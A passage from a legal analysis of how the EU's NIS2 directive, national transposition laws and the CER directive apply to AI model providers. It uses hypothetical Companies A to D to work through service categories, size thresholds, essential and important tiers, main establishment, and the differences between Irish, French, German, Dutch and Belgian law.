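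The definition of a search engine could lose its legal source, because the Digital Omnibus would repeal the 2019 regulation that contains it, as the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* confirms. This November 2025 proposal is separate from the one that amended the AI Act. Göhsl points out that the Digital Markets Act would then need another definition and suggests using the opportunity to cover AI services. NIS2 also takes its definition from the 2019 regulation. The European Commission's proposal to amend NIS2 adds definitions of small mid-cap companies and submarine data infrastructure but does not replace the one for search engines. If the legislature repeals the regulation, it will have to preserve the definition or write a new one.

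Annex II also lists online marketplaces and social networking platforms. According to NCSC-FI, a marketplace lets consumers buy from sellers other than the platform itself, so a lab's own subscription shop does not count, but a chatbot that let users complete purchases from other traders might. A social networking platform lets users connect and communicate with each other. A public feed of generated videos could meet that definition, but a private conversation with a model would not.

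### Research organisations

Article 6(41) defines a research organisation as an entity whose primary goal is to conduct applied research or experimental development in order to exploit the results commercially. The definition excludes educational institutions, although Article 2(5) allows member states to extend NIS2 to them, particularly where they carry out critical research. A research organisation does not need to serve customers, so a lab can fall into this category before it has released anything.

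Recital 36 takes the meanings of applied research and experimental development from the 2015 edition of the *Frascati Manual*, the OECD's guide to research statistics. In the manual, applied research is original investigation with a specific practical aim. Experimental development draws on and adds to existing knowledge to create or improve products and processes. Basic research has no particular application in view and falls outside the NIS2 definition. Training a new general-purpose model will often be experimental development, because the developers are working towards a product and cannot be sure their methods will succeed. Selling the finished model or running it for customers is not research.

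Much of a lab's work therefore qualifies, but research must also be its primary goal. A lab with a successful chatbot can argue that its goal is to sell a service and that research is a means to that end, as it is for a carmaker. If a company qualified just by developing its own products, the category would include a large part of high-tech industry. The health entries in Annex I offer some support for this argument, because they cover entities that carry out research and development on medicines without requiring research to be their primary goal. The legislature evidently used different words when it wanted to cover companies that do research alongside other business.

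Recital 36 weakens the argument, however, because it lists developing a product and providing a service among the ways of exploiting research. A research organisation can therefore sell what it invents instead of licensing it. The recital also refers to entities that focus "the essential part of their activities" on research, which suggests looking at what the company does as well as its stated mission. Spending and staff time would be sensible evidence, but they may conflict. A lab could spend most of its money on training runs while most of its employees worked on sales, support and keeping the service online.

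The research organisation category best fits a lab that is developing models for future sale and has few customers so far. It fits a company with millions of subscribers much less well, because its research supports an established service. Authorities could reasonably disagree about labs between these two. If a lab already sells an API or web search, whether it counts as a research organisation will rarely decide whether NIS2 applies. A non-profit lab that gives its models away and has no commercial plans is not a research organisation in this sense.

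### Releasing weights alone

A lab that only publishes model weights provides none of the services on the NIS2 list. It does not give users a pool of computing resources, house their equipment or operate their systems. NCSC-FI distinguishes outsourcing from software supplied for the customer's own use, and publishing weights closely resembles the second.

The weights cannot search the web by themselves, and if a user connects them to a search tool, the publisher is not providing the search. Offering the weights for download does not make the publisher a content delivery network either. Under Article 6(32), such a network delivers content on behalf of content and service providers, while the publisher distributes its own files, often through another company's site.

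This result reflects the service categories in NIS2, which cover continuing services, while a downloaded model is closer to a product. An outage at the publisher would not stop the copies users already have, and no one would need to steal weights that anyone can download. The result may still look arbitrary when thousands of businesses rely on the same downloaded model, because a tampered file could expose all of them to attack.

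The publisher's position changes if it adds services. A contract to install the model at a customer's site and keep it running would probably be a managed service. Offering a hosted version would raise the question of whether the publisher provides a cloud computing service.

### Results for Companies A to D

| Company | Data-centre service | Managed service | Online search engine | Research organisation |
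|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Only if its staff or agents run business customers' systems | Yes, if its chatbot searches the web | Probably not |
| B | Yes, for leased capacity that is not a cloud service | Only if it also runs customers' systems | Only if it adds web search | Probably not |
| C | Yes, if it houses customers' equipment | Very likely | Only if it offers web search | No |
| D | No | Only if it takes on installation or maintenance contracts | No | Probably, if its aims are commercial |

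Web search matters most to Company A. If an authority decided that A's API and chatbot were not cloud services, NIS2 would still cover A as a search engine provider, provided the chatbot searches the web. A could avoid this by removing web search, but that would make the product worse and leave the cloud question open. Being covered only as a search engine provider would also affect A's tier.

Company B uses part of its data centre for training and rents out the rest. The training halls alone would fall under the in-house exclusion, but the rented capacity is a service whether an authority calls it cloud computing or a data centre service. Company C is a cloud provider anyway, so it gains little from disputing these categories.

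Company D's status under NIS2 depends on where its €15 million turnover comes from. If D licenses its models to businesses or develops versions for paying clients, it is probably a research organisation, even though it also gives weights away. If the money comes from public grants and D has no plans to sell anything, it falls outside NIS2.

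## Working out the tier and the supervising country

A company's category and size determine whether NIS2 covers it and in which tier. A lab with a hosted model and at least 250 staff is normally an essential entity. A lab listed only for web search or research is normally an important entity, whatever its size. Most digital providers answer to a single member state, which for a lab run from outside the EU is often the country of its main European office.

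### Staff, turnover and balance sheet

Article 2 of NIS2 (*Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council*) takes its size classes from the *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003*, the EU's general definition of small and medium-sized businesses. The definition combines headcount with annual turnover and the balance-sheet total, which is the value of everything the company owns.

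- A company is at least medium-sized if it has 50 or more staff, or if its turnover and balance-sheet total are both above €10 million.
- It is large, meaning above the medium-sized ceilings, if it has 250 or more staff, or if its turnover is above €50 million and its balance-sheet total is above €43 million.

A company moves into a higher size class if its headcount exceeds the limit, or if its turnover and balance sheet total both exceed theirs. This matters for AI labs, which may raise large sums long before they sell much. A start-up with 40 staff, €500 million in the bank and no sales is a small enterprise, so NIS2 would normally not cover it even if it hosted a model. With the same 40 staff, it would become medium-sized once its turnover passed €10 million and large once its turnover passed €50 million.

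*NIS2 Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, from Ireland's NCSC, describes a medium-sized enterprise as one with 50 to 249 people and either a turnover of €10–50 million or a balance-sheet total of €10–43 million. This simplified definition can mislead. Read literally, it excludes a lab with 60 staff and a turnover and balance-sheet total of €2 million each. Under the Recommendation, that lab is medium-sized because a small enterprise must have fewer than 50 staff.

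Headcount is measured in full-time work over a whole year, so a person who works half-time counts as half. Apprentices don't count. Contractors count only if they work under the company's direction and national law treats them as employees, so a lab that pays thousands of freelancers to rate its model's answers can probably leave most of them out.

The figures come from the latest approved annual accounts, and a company changes size class only after crossing a threshold in two consecutive accounting periods. A lab that grew from 40 to 300 staff in a year could remain small until its second set of accounts closed. NIS2 does not mention this two-year rule, but it expressly excludes one other provision of the Recommendation, which suggests that the rest applies. The excluded provision prevents a company from counting as small or medium-sized if public bodies control 25% or more of it. A small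 lab part-owned by a state therefore doesn't count as large under NIS2 for that reason alone.

### Owners and subsidiaries

A company that belongs to a group has to count more than its own staff and money. If one company controls another, for example through a majority of the votes or the right to appoint most of the board, the two are linked enterprises and each adds all of the other's figures to its own. A holding of 25% or more without control makes them partner enterprises, and each adds the other's figures in proportion to the holding. If the holding is below 25% and gives no control, neither company adds the other's figures.

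Two labs with similar staff and products can be in different size classes because of who invested in them. If a cloud company with 100,000 staff owns 30% of a 40-person lab, the lab adds 30,000 people to its headcount and becomes large. If a venture capital firm held the same 30%, the lab would normally count only its own staff, because venture capital companies, universities and institutional investors can hold 25% or more without becoming partners, provided they don't control the lab.

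The count includes staff outside the EU. If Company A's Dublin office is a subsidiary with 150 employees, it must add the staff of its American parent, which makes it large. If the office is only a branch, it is part of the American company, so the result is the same.

Recital 16 of NIS2 lets member states soften this rule where it would be disproportionate. A state may consider how independent a company is from its owners, particularly in the systems it uses and the services it provides, and may then place it in a lower class if its own figures would put it there. A 30-person lab owned by a carmaker would be a good candidate if it still runs its own servers and sells its own product. A's Dublin subsidiary would not, because it sells its parent's models and depends on its parent's systems. This option is up to each state, so a company can't rely on it unless the national rules allow it.

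Adding a group's figures to a company's own changes the company's size but not its category, so a subsidiary that only does the accounts for a large cloud group doesn't become a cloud provider.

### Essential, important or neither

Articles 2 and 3 combine category and size as follows.

| Size | Annex I, such as cloud, data-centre and managed services | Annex II, such as search engines and research organisations |
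|---|---|---|
| Small | Normally outside NIS2 | Normally outside NIS2 |
| Medium-sized | Important | Important |
| Large | Essential | Important |

The size in the table is the size of the whole company. A large company with a cloud business is an essential entity even if that business has only ten customers.

Some companies fall under both annexes. A lab with 400 staff, an API and a chatbot that searches the web is essential as a cloud provider and important as a search engine provider. Recital 21 acknowledges that a company can meet the criteria for both tiers and suggests that the Commission could issue guidance. The whole company is probably essential, because Article 3 classifies entities rather than services, and a company can be important only if it does not qualify as essential. NCSC likewise tells companies that operate in several sectors to follow the strictest rules that apply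 to them.

Company A is an essential entity because it is a cloud provider, but it would be an important entity if NIS2 covered it only for web search. Company B's headcount alone makes it essential. It would still be essential with 200 staff, because its turnover and balance-sheet total are both €120 million. However, it would drop to important under the small mid-cap class that the European Commission proposed in January 2026.

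### When size does not matter

NIS2 covers a few types of company at any size, including telecoms networks and domain-name registries. It also covers a small company in any listed category if the company meets one of four criteria in Article 2(2):

- It is the only provider in a member state of a service that is essential for critical social or economic activities.
- Disruption of its service could significantly affect public safety, public security or public health.
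- Disruption of its service could create a significant systemic risk, particularly across borders.
- It has specific national or regional importance for its sector, or for sectors that depend on it.

A 30-person lab could meet the public-safety criterion if it hosted a model that most of a country's emergency call centres relied on. The member state could then identify it as either essential or important. There is some doubt about whether NIS2 covers the lab before then, because Article 2(2) reads as if meeting a criterion is enough, while Article 3 refers to companies that a member state has identified. A small lab that plainly meets a criterion would be unwise to assume it is outside NIS2 just because no authority has contacted it.

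A member state can use the same criteria to move a large search engine provider or research organisation up to the essential tier. Under Recital 140, the Commission should also consider, when it reviews NIS2, whether very large online platforms could be essential entities. The recital does not mention very large search engines, the category in which the Commission has designated ChatGPT.

These criteria apply only to types of company already listed in the annexes. A government could not use them against a non-profit lab that only trains models and publishes weights, even if it thought the lab's work was vital to national security. A lab whose model poses systemic risk under the AI Act doesn't automatically meet the NIS2 systemic-risk criterion, because NIS2 uses the term for the disruption of a service and the AI Act uses it for what a model can do. To cover such a lab, a government would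 have to use another power, such as adding a sector in its national law, which NCSC expects the Irish government to be able to do. CER identification is another route to the essential tier, but only for the categories on CER's own list.

### Finding the main establishment

Under Article 26, providers of cloud, data-centre, managed and search services answer to the member state where they have their main establishment. The same rule covers content delivery networks, online marketplaces and social networking platforms. A company finds its main establishment by working through three places in order:

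1. The member state where it mostly takes its decisions on managing cybersecurity risks.
2. If it takes those decisions outside the EU, or no single state stands out, the member state where it carries out its cybersecurity operations.
3. If that doesn't settle the matter either, the member state where it has the establishment with the most employees.

Security decisions would include how much to spend and which risks to accept. Security operations are the daily work of watching for intruders, fixing weaknesses and responding to attacks.

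Company A takes its decisions in San Francisco, so its supervising country depends first on where it carries out security operations. If a team in Dublin monitors A's systems overnight California time, Ireland supervises A. If A's security staff are all in California, A is supervised by the EU country where it has the most employees, which is also Ireland because Dublin is A's only EU office.

The answer could change if A opened an office in Munich with 20 security engineers and had no security team in Dublin. Germany would then supervise A, even though Dublin had far more staff. If both offices had security teams, the answer would be less certain, because Article 26 does not explain how to treat divided operations. DLA Piper's *NIS2 directive explained* (2025) describes the test as where a company "primarily" carries out its operations, which would favour the larger team. An authority could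 instead decide that neither state is clearly the main one and use total headcount.

Decisions can also be split between countries. Suppose A's board in San Francisco set its security policy, but managers in Dublin decided how to apply it to European services. The article's test is where the company mostly takes its decisions, which would still be San Francisco. Recital 114 refers to where it mostly takes them "in the Union", which suggests Dublin. The difference would matter if A's security operations were in Munich, because the article's wording would then favour Germany and the recital's would favour Ireland.

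Under recital 114 of NIS2, having systems in a country does not in itself create a main establishment there, so a lab could run its models in Sweden and be supervised by France. An establishment can be a branch or a subsidiary, but it must carry out real activity through stable arrangements, so a letterbox address would not be enough. A group's main establishment is that of its controlling company.

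NCSC describes the test more loosely, as the location of a company's headquarters. This often gives the right answer because, according to the recital, a company will normally make its security decisions at its central administration in the EU. It gives the wrong answer if the company's European headquarters handles sales and legal work while another office handles security.

According to DLA Piper, it is unclear whether a company's main establishment moves when the company moves its decision-making to another country. Article 27 suggests that it does, because companies must give the authorities the address of their main establishment and report any change within three months. DLA Piper also advises companies to record why they chose their main establishment and keep evidence of how they make security decisions, since an authority may challenge the choice.

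A company must also tell the authority which category it belongs to, where its other EU establishments are and which member states it provides services in. ENISA keeps most of this information in a register. Article 3 requires some of the same details for the national list of covered entities but allows only two weeks to report changes, so two weeks is the safer deadline.

### Companies with no establishment in the EU

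A digital provider that offers services in the EU but has no establishment there must appoint a representative. The representative can be a person or a company, but it must be in a member state where the provider offers services and must have a written mandate. Authorities can contact the representative instead of the provider, including about incident reports, but they can still take action against the provider itself.

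The provider then falls under the jurisdiction of the state where its representative is established. This gives it more choice than a company with an EU office has. A Canadian lab with customers in every member state could choose any of the 27 countries, while Company A is tied to the place where it has real operations or staff. If the lab appoints nobody, it loses its single supervisor, and any member state where it provides services can take legal action against it.

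Under recital 116, a provider counts as offering services in the EU if it is planning to serve people in at least one member state. A website that people in the EU can open is not enough to show such a plan. Pricing in euros and letting customers order in Polish would suggest one, as would mentioning EU customers. A lab that sells API access worldwide, accepts European billing addresses and advertises its German clients would have difficulty denying that it plans to serve people in the EU.

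The AI Act has a separate rule on representatives. Company A doesn't need a representative under NIS2 because it has an office in Dublin, but it must appoint one for its models under the AI Act because its seat is in the United States. Its Irish subsidiary, if it has one, could take on that role. The AI Act has no equivalent of the main-establishment test for model providers, because the AI Office supervises them wherever they are based.

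### Research organisations

Research organisations fall under the ordinary rule and answer to the member state where they are established, because they are not on the Article 26 list of digital providers. A research organisation with laboratories in Austria and Italy can fall under both countries, each applying its own law. Under Recital 113, the authorities should cooperate and not punish the same conduct twice.

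The article mentions only establishment, so Company D should not come under another country's supervision merely because people there download its weights. The recital might suggest instead that a research organisation answers to every country where it has customers, because it also refers to companies that provide services in more than one member state.

If D launched a hosted API that counted as a cloud service, D would come under the main-establishment rule instead. It would still be an important entity because it is only medium-sized, but it would have one supervisor even if it had offices in several countries.

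The duty to appoint a representative does not currently apply to research organisations outside the EU. The European Commission has proposed extending it to every essential or important entity that offers services in the EU without being established there. Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes targeted amendments to NIS2 to simplify compliance* calls the wording unclear. The wording fits research organisations particularly badly, since they may do all their research abroad and offer no service in the EU.

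### Where OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral have offices

OpenAI's Irish company, OpenAI Ireland Ltd, has an address in central Dublin, according to the German parliament's lobbying register (Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025). Since February 2024 it has provided ChatGPT to users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and Switzerland. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* reports that OpenAI also planned to make it the data controller for those users, responsible for their personal data. The Irish company also publishes OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* under the Digital Services Act.

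Ireland is therefore the most likely supervisor for OpenAI under NIS2, but these facts do not prove it. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company's main establishment is normally its central administration in the EU, unless another EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data. Under NIS2, it depends on where the company makes decisions about cybersecurity. A company with its privacy team in Dublin and its security team in Munich could therefore answer to Ireland under the GDPR and Germany under NIS2.

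Anthropic has an office in Dublin, and in November 2025 it announced two more, in Paris and Munich. Its offices in London and Zurich can't be its main establishment because neither city is in the EU. If Anthropic takes its security decisions in California, the supervising country is the one where an EU office carries out its security operations. If no EU office does, it is the country of the EU office with the most employees.

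Mistral's headquarters are in Paris. If it takes its cybersecurity decisions there, France supervises it, wherever in the EU it puts its data centres.

### Results for Companies A to D

Company C, the global cloud company, may operate through subsidiaries in several countries, but under the rule for groups it still has a single supervising country, which depends on where it takes its security decisions. B and D are based in the EU, and in the table B is assumed to take its security decisions at its headquarters.

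| Company | Size | Tier | Supervising country |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large: 3,000 staff | Essential as a cloud provider; important if NIS2 covers it only for web search | Ireland |
| B | Large: 500 staff | Essential | The member state where it has its headquarters |
| C | Large: far above every threshold | Essential | One member state, depending on where it takes its security decisions |
| D | Medium-sized: 120 staff and €15 million turnover | Important if it is a research organisation; otherwise outside NIS2 | The member state where it is established, or each of them if there are several |

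## How national laws differ

By December 2026 most member states had put NIS2 into national law, but Ireland and France had not. Ireland probably supervises several large American labs, and France is home to Mistral. Both countries still apply lighter rules from 2018, which cover cloud and search providers but not research organisations. Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium apply NIS2, although Germany lets a company disregard a negligible line of business.

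### Which countries are late

Only four countries met the 17 October 2024 deadline for transposing NIS2 into national law, according to Pinsent Masons' *NIS2*. They were Belgium, Croatia, Italy and Lithuania, the only member states not listed as late in the European Commission's *Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2 Directive* (2024). On 28 November 2024, the Commission sent letters of formal notice to the other 23 states, which opened infringement procedures, the process it uses against states that breach EU law.

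The next step is a reasoned opinion, a last warning that normally gives the state two months to comply. The Commission sent one to 19 states on 7 May 2025. Euronews' *Eight EU countries still missing cyber rules for critical sectors* (2025) listed Bulgaria, France, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain and Sweden as having no law in August 2025. The list omits Germany, whose law took effect only in December, so the number was higher than eight.

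On 8 July 2026 the Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the Court of Justice. It asked for a lump sum from each country and daily penalties until the country notifies complete transposition (European Commission, *July infringements package*, 2026). Ireland's lump sum could be €2.8 million (The Irish Times, *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines*, 2026). The states, not the companies that their laws should have covered, would pay these penalties.

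The Dutch law took effect five weeks after the referral. France and Ireland were still late in early December. Spain was late at the time of the referral, and its government had approved a first draft of a law in January 2025.

These cases concern states that have not notified a complete law. The Commission can also sue a state whose law is complete but conflicts with the directive it implements, and Germany's rule on negligible activities might lead to such a case.

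### What a late law means for a company

A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, so the Irish authorities cannot fine Company A for breaching NIS2 until an Irish law applies. The Court of Justice confirmed in *Kolpinghuis Nijmegen* (1987) that a state that has failed to transpose a directive may not rely on it against a private party. A customer cannot sue Company A for breaching the directive either.

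National courts must still interpret existing law in line with a directive as far as possible, as the Court of Justice held in *Marleasing* (1990). They could use NIS2 to clarify a vague phrase in an older cybersecurity law, but not to add a category of company that the law leaves out, because a court need not read a national law against its own wording.

As an EU regulation, Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 already applies in Ireland and France. But it only fills in the detail of two NIS2 duties that national law imposes on companies: taking security measures and reporting significant incidents. The regulation therefore seems unlikely to bind cloud providers on its own. Even if an authority successfully argued that it did, the authority would still need a national law giving it the power to inspect and fine.

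NIS2 gives Ireland sole jurisdiction over a cloud provider with its main establishment there, so other countries' authorities, such as Germany's, may not take over A's supervision even though Ireland is late. Germany's authority could act against A on German territory if Ireland asked for help, but only within the scope of that request.

NIS2 may still affect A through its contracts. A Belgian hospital that is an essential entity must manage security risks from its suppliers. It can make security measures and prompt warning of incidents a condition of buying access to A's API. A would then owe these duties to the hospital, not to a regulator, and could negotiate them.

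The delay does not affect the AI Act. If A's model poses systemic risk, A has the same duties to protect the model and report serious incidents in Ireland as in Germany.

### Five countries compared

| Country | Position in early December 2026 | Authority for cloud and search providers | NIS2 registration | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Bill published but not passed | Communications regulator (ComReg), under the 2024 plan | Not yet required | Depends on the final law |
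| France | Both houses have voted for a bill but must agree on one text | ANSSI | Not yet required | Depends on the final law |
| Germany | In force since 6 December 2025 | BSI | Within three months of coming under the law; 6 March 2026 for companies it covered from the start | Must implement and monitor security measures; liable to their own company |
| Netherlands | In force since 15 August 2026 | RDI, the digital infrastructure inspectorate | Required since 15 August 2026 | Responsible for their organisation's cybersecurity |
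| Belgium | In force since 18 October 2024 | CCB | 18 December 2024 for most digital providers; 18 March 2025 for others | Must approve and oversee security measures; can be liable for breaches |

Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium closely follow NIS2's definitions of cloud computing, data-centre services and research organisations. The arguments about on-demand administration, in-house data centres and the primary goal of research are therefore much the same in all three. None of them has added a category for AI developers, and neither the French government's original bill nor Ireland's 2024 plan included one.

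The definitions differ more in Ireland and France, because the 2018 rules in both countries implement the first NIS directive. Those rules cover three kinds of digital service provider (cloud services, online search engines and online marketplaces) and exempt small companies. Their cloud definition lacks the condition about on-demand administration, so a lab in Dublin or Paris will have a stronger argument under the new law than it has today that its API is not a cloud service.

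The older definition of a search engine is narrower than the one in NIS2. It covers services that return links, while NIS2 covers services that return results in any format. A chatbot that searches the web and cites its sources with links could meet both definitions, but one that gives only a written answer would be unlikely to meet the older one.

The 2018 rules for digital providers have no category for data-centre services, managed services or research organisations. A lab that comes under NIS2 only through one of these categories has no duties as a digital provider yet in Ireland or France.

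### Ireland

Ireland's government approved the drafting of a National Cyber Security Bill in July 2024, according to gov.ie's *General Scheme of the National Cyber Security Bill 2024* (2024). Two years later, the Law Society Gazette's *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill* (2026) reported that the bill was on the government's list for priority publication but still marked as work in progress. On 2 December, Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published* (2026) reported that the cabinet had approved the bill's publication. Both houses of parliament must still pass it.

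Until then, Irish regulations from 2018 apply to cloud and search providers. These regulations implement the first NIS directive, which the EU repealed in October 2024, but they stand until Ireland revokes them because repealing a directive does not repeal the national rules that implement it. They require providers to take suitable security measures and report incidents with a substantial impact. Supervision is light, since the authority does not inspect routinely and acts only after it receives evidence that a digital provider has broken the rules.

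Which body will regulate a lab in Ireland is not quite settled. According to the encyclopaedia article *National Cyber Security Bill 2024 (Ireland)*, the 2024 plan assigned digital infrastructure, managed services and digital providers to ComReg. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) would have supervised sectors that had no regulator, which would include research. The 2026 bill keeps the NCSC as lead authority but provides for twelve sectoral authorities, more than the 2024 plan named, so the government may have changed the allocation.

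NIS2 requires a company's management body to approve its security measures and oversee how staff carry them out, and states must make it possible to hold managers liable. According to Mondaq's *Cyberattacks are an imminent threat during Ireland's EU presidency*, the extent of that liability in Ireland depends on the bill. If A's Dublin office is only a branch, the American company would be the regulated entity, so its directors in San Francisco could be liable. If the Dublin office is a subsidiary with its own contracts and services, the subsidiary's directors are more likely to be liable.

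### France

The French National Assembly passed its bill on critical infrastructure and cybersecurity on 17 November 2026, by 464 votes to 64. The Senate had approved a different version in March 2025, and the two houses must now agree on a common text. LCP's *Cybersécurité* (2026) projects that the number of organisations with stronger cybersecurity duties will rise from about 500 to between 15,000 and 18,000. The bill also gives ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, more power to check on them.

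*Les députés adoptent de nouvelles règles pour des milliers d'organisations* (Musset, 2026) reports that French companies will be brought into compliance gradually, with the end of 2028 as the target. NIS2 does not provide for this delay, as it required states to apply its duties from 18 October 2024. A lab in Paris can still rely on the dates in the final French law, because ANSSI can enforce only French law against it. Until the text is final, a lab would be unwise to assume a general exemption until the end of 2028, since some duties, such as registration, could easily start earlier.

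Under a new power, ANSSI could order a company to tell its customers about a cyberattack, or could announce the attack publicly (Loupia, 2026, *Projet de loi NIS 2*). The power is new to France but does not go beyond EU law, since Article 23 of NIS2 already lets authorities inform the public, after consulting the company, when this is necessary to prevent or deal with a significant incident.

The government's original bill went beyond the NIS2 minimum by using the directive's option to include educational institutions that carry out research, which could cover a university that trains models. A commercial lab such as Company D would not need this extension, because it can already qualify as a research organisation. The bill would also have let a sanctions committee temporarily bar the managers of an essential entity from running it. NIS2 itself provides for this penalty when an essential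 entity ignores an order to correct its failings.

### Germany and negligible activities

Germany's law has two features that could help a model provider. The less controversial one is an exception to the rule that a company must add the staff and financial figures of linked and partner companies to its own when working out its size. Germany leaves those figures out if the company sets up and runs its IT systems independently of the others, so a small lab with a large owner can still count as small.

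The second feature is section 28(3) of the BSI Act, which lets a company disregard activities that are negligible relative to its whole business when it works out which of the listed categories it belongs to. The Act sets no percentage. In its explanatory notes, the government points to the number of staff who work on the activity, its turnover and its share of the balance sheet, and says the aim is to keep a minor sideline from triggering disproportionate duties.

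Suppose a lab in Munich has 300 staff and earns €40 million a year, nearly all of it from licensing models that customers run on their own machines. It also has a small API, which is run by three employees and brings in €300,000. The API is probably a cloud service, which would make the whole company an essential entity under the directive because it has at least 250 staff. Under the German rule, the lab could disregard the API because it accounts for only 1% of staff and less than 1% of turnover. The lab would then be an important entity if its primary goal is commercial research, and would fall outside NIS2 if it fits no other category.

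If the API instead earned €6 million, or 15% of turnover, it would be hard to call negligible. Free services are harder to judge. A free chatbot might bring in nothing and need only a few staff, yet occupy half of the lab's servers and have a million users. It would seem negligible by turnover but not by the value of the servers it uses, so the lab would have a weak case if it relied on turnover alone. It is also unclear whether a company with several small sidelines should assess them separately or together.

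The main objection to the German rule is that NIS2 has no general exception for sidelines, only specific ones in some sectors. A state may go beyond the directive but may not cover fewer companies than it requires. Belgium's CCB reads the directive this way in its FAQ, counting a listed service even if it is ancillary, unless the definition of the service refers to the main activity. The German rule also has effects outside Germany, because if Germany leaves out the Munich lab, no other country can supervise the API, even if most of its users are in Belgium.

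The objection to Germany's rule is stronger than the argument for it. The EU legislature considered proportionality when it set the size thresholds and wrote the sideline exceptions, and Germany has in effect added an exception for every sector. In the rule's favour, proportionality is a general principle of EU law, and it does seem excessive to place a 300-person company in the strictest tier because of a service that three people run.

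If the Court of Justice found that the rule breached NIS2, Germany would have to change it. Until then, the Munich lab would not have to meet the duties the rule leaves out, because the directive cannot impose them directly on the lab. The more immediate risk for the lab is that the BSI or a German court reads "negligible" narrowly to keep the rule as close to the directive as possible. A lab that relies on section 28(3) should therefore record its figures and recheck them whenever the sideline grows.

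A German company's managers must put its security measures into practice, monitor them and attend regular training. If they culpably neglect these duties and the company suffers a loss, they are liable to the company under the ordinary rules of company law. The company would normally bring the claim, so a customer who loses data cannot use this provision to sue the company's chief executive.

### The Netherlands and Belgium

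The Dutch upper house approved the country's NIS2 and CER laws together. Telecompaper's *NIS2, CER laws to take effect in Netherlands from 15 August* reports around 8,000 affected organisations. The NIS2 law, the Cyberbeveiligingswet, makes board members responsible for the security of their organisation and its suppliers, according to Skipr's *Langverwachte Cyberbeveiligingswet nu van kracht* (2026), which covers the law's effect on healthcare.

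*Helft organisaties mist deadline registratie Cyberbeveiligingswet (NIS2)* (Monterie, 2026) reported that the Dutch register held 2,942 entries two days before the law took effect, roughly a third of the 8,000 to 10,000 organisations the law covers. An organisation that has not registered is still covered, because its duties depend on its category and size. A lab in Amsterdam with a hosted model has had NIS2 duties since 15 August 2026, even if it has never contacted an authority.

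Belgium was the first of the five countries to legislate and is in one respect the strictest. It requires essential entities either to have their security assessed regularly against a recognised standard, such as ISO 27001 or Belgium's own CyberFundamentals framework, or to submit to inspection by the CCB. The directive lets authorities order audits but does not require every essential entity to be assessed regularly. Entities that the Belgian law covered from the start had to reach a first stage by 18 April 2026 and have until 18 April 2027 to complete the process.

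### What a country may add

Belgium can do this because NIS2 is a minimum-harmonisation law. Article 5 lets member states adopt or keep rules that ensure a higher level of cybersecurity, provided they are consistent with EU law. A state could include smaller companies, require certified products or add a sector, for example to cover labs that only train models and publish weights.

A state that did this would have to avoid a conflict with the AI Act. According to the Act's first recital, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act expressly authorises them to. A duty on all large research companies to secure their networks is unlikely to count as such a restriction, while requiring labs to get a national licence to train a model very likely would. A duty on AI labs alone to protect model weights from theft would be more likely to count than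 the general security duty but less likely than the licence, since the AI Act already regulates this for systemic-risk models.

States are also limited in whom they can regulate. If France adds a duty for cloud providers, it cannot enforce that duty as NIS2 law against a lab that Ireland supervises. In *Google Ireland* (2023), which concerned an Austrian law on online platforms, the Court of Justice likewise held that a state may not impose general obligations on online services established in other member states. Research organisations have less protection because they can fall under several countries' laws at once.

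For cloud, data-centre, managed and search services, Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets out security measures in its annex and defines significant incidents in its articles. These rules are the same for a Belgian cloud provider and a German one. Member states still control how companies register, how they prove compliance and how authorities punish breaches.

It is less clear whether a state may set stricter technical rules on a subject the regulation covers. Article 5 permits a higher level of security, but recital 84 of NIS2 calls for a high degree of harmonisation for these providers because they work across borders. A national rule would be invalid if it made the regulation impossible to follow, but could probably stand if it were only stricter. The Commission has proposed limits on such additions. The regulation does not apply to research organisations, so Company D has to look to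 national law for its detailed security rules.

### Results for Companies A and B

Company A has its only EU office in Dublin, so for now it is under Irish jurisdiction, where the 2018 regulations apply. Those regulations probably cover its API as a cloud service, and Company A cannot avoid them by arguing that its customers have nothing to administer. If a hosted model counts as a cloud service under the new definition, Company A will become an essential entity when the Irish bill takes effect.

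A's position would change at once if Germany became its supervising country, which could happen if A put its only European security team in Munich. A would then have three months to register with the BSI and would have the full duties of an essential entity. The German rule on negligible activities would not help, because the chatbot and API are A's main business. Keeping security work in Dublin could save a lab in this position some trouble for a few months but would bring little benefit in the long run.

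Company B sells access to its models and rents out computing, and the result depends on where it has its headquarters.

| B's headquarters | What applies to B in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ireland | The 2018 regulations, for its cloud services but not for any data-centre services that fall outside the cloud definition |
| France | The 2018 law, with the same gap |
| Germany | Full duties as an essential entity; the negligible-activity rule helps only if both hosting and model access are tiny parts of the business |
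| Netherlands | Full duties as an essential entity since 15 August 2026 |
| Belgium | Full duties as an essential entity since 18 October 2024, plus regular assessment of its security |

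## When a model provider could be a critical entity

A model provider is a critical entity only if a member state has identified it as one. To be eligible, it must run a listed service from infrastructure in that state. For a model provider, that means cloud computing, data-centre services or possibly content delivery. Identification brings almost no duties under CER itself. It mainly makes the provider an essential entity under NIS2 regardless of size, so it matters most to a small or medium-sized provider whose model other critical services cannot operate without.

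### How a state identifies a critical entity

Each state first had to adopt a resilience strategy and assess the risks to its essential services, both by 17 January 2026. The risk assessment covers accidents, natural disasters, pandemics, sabotage and terrorism. It must also consider how far each sector depends on the others and on companies outside the EU. The state then uses the results to decide which companies are critical, with a deadline of 17 July 2026, and must review its list at least every four years.

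*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2450* (2023) lists the essential services that authorities use for the risk assessment. The list includes cloud computing and data centre services, with no minimum size. But under recital 5, a listed activity counts only if it is crucial enough to meet CER's definition of an essential service. A hosted model used mainly for casual writing may be a cloud service, but it is unlikely to meet that definition. The list is not exhaustive, so a state could add hosted AI models as a separate service, but the provider would still have to belong to a category in CER's annex.

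Article 6 then sets three criteria, and a company must meet all of them:

- It provides at least one essential service.
- It operates in the member state, and its critical infrastructure is there.
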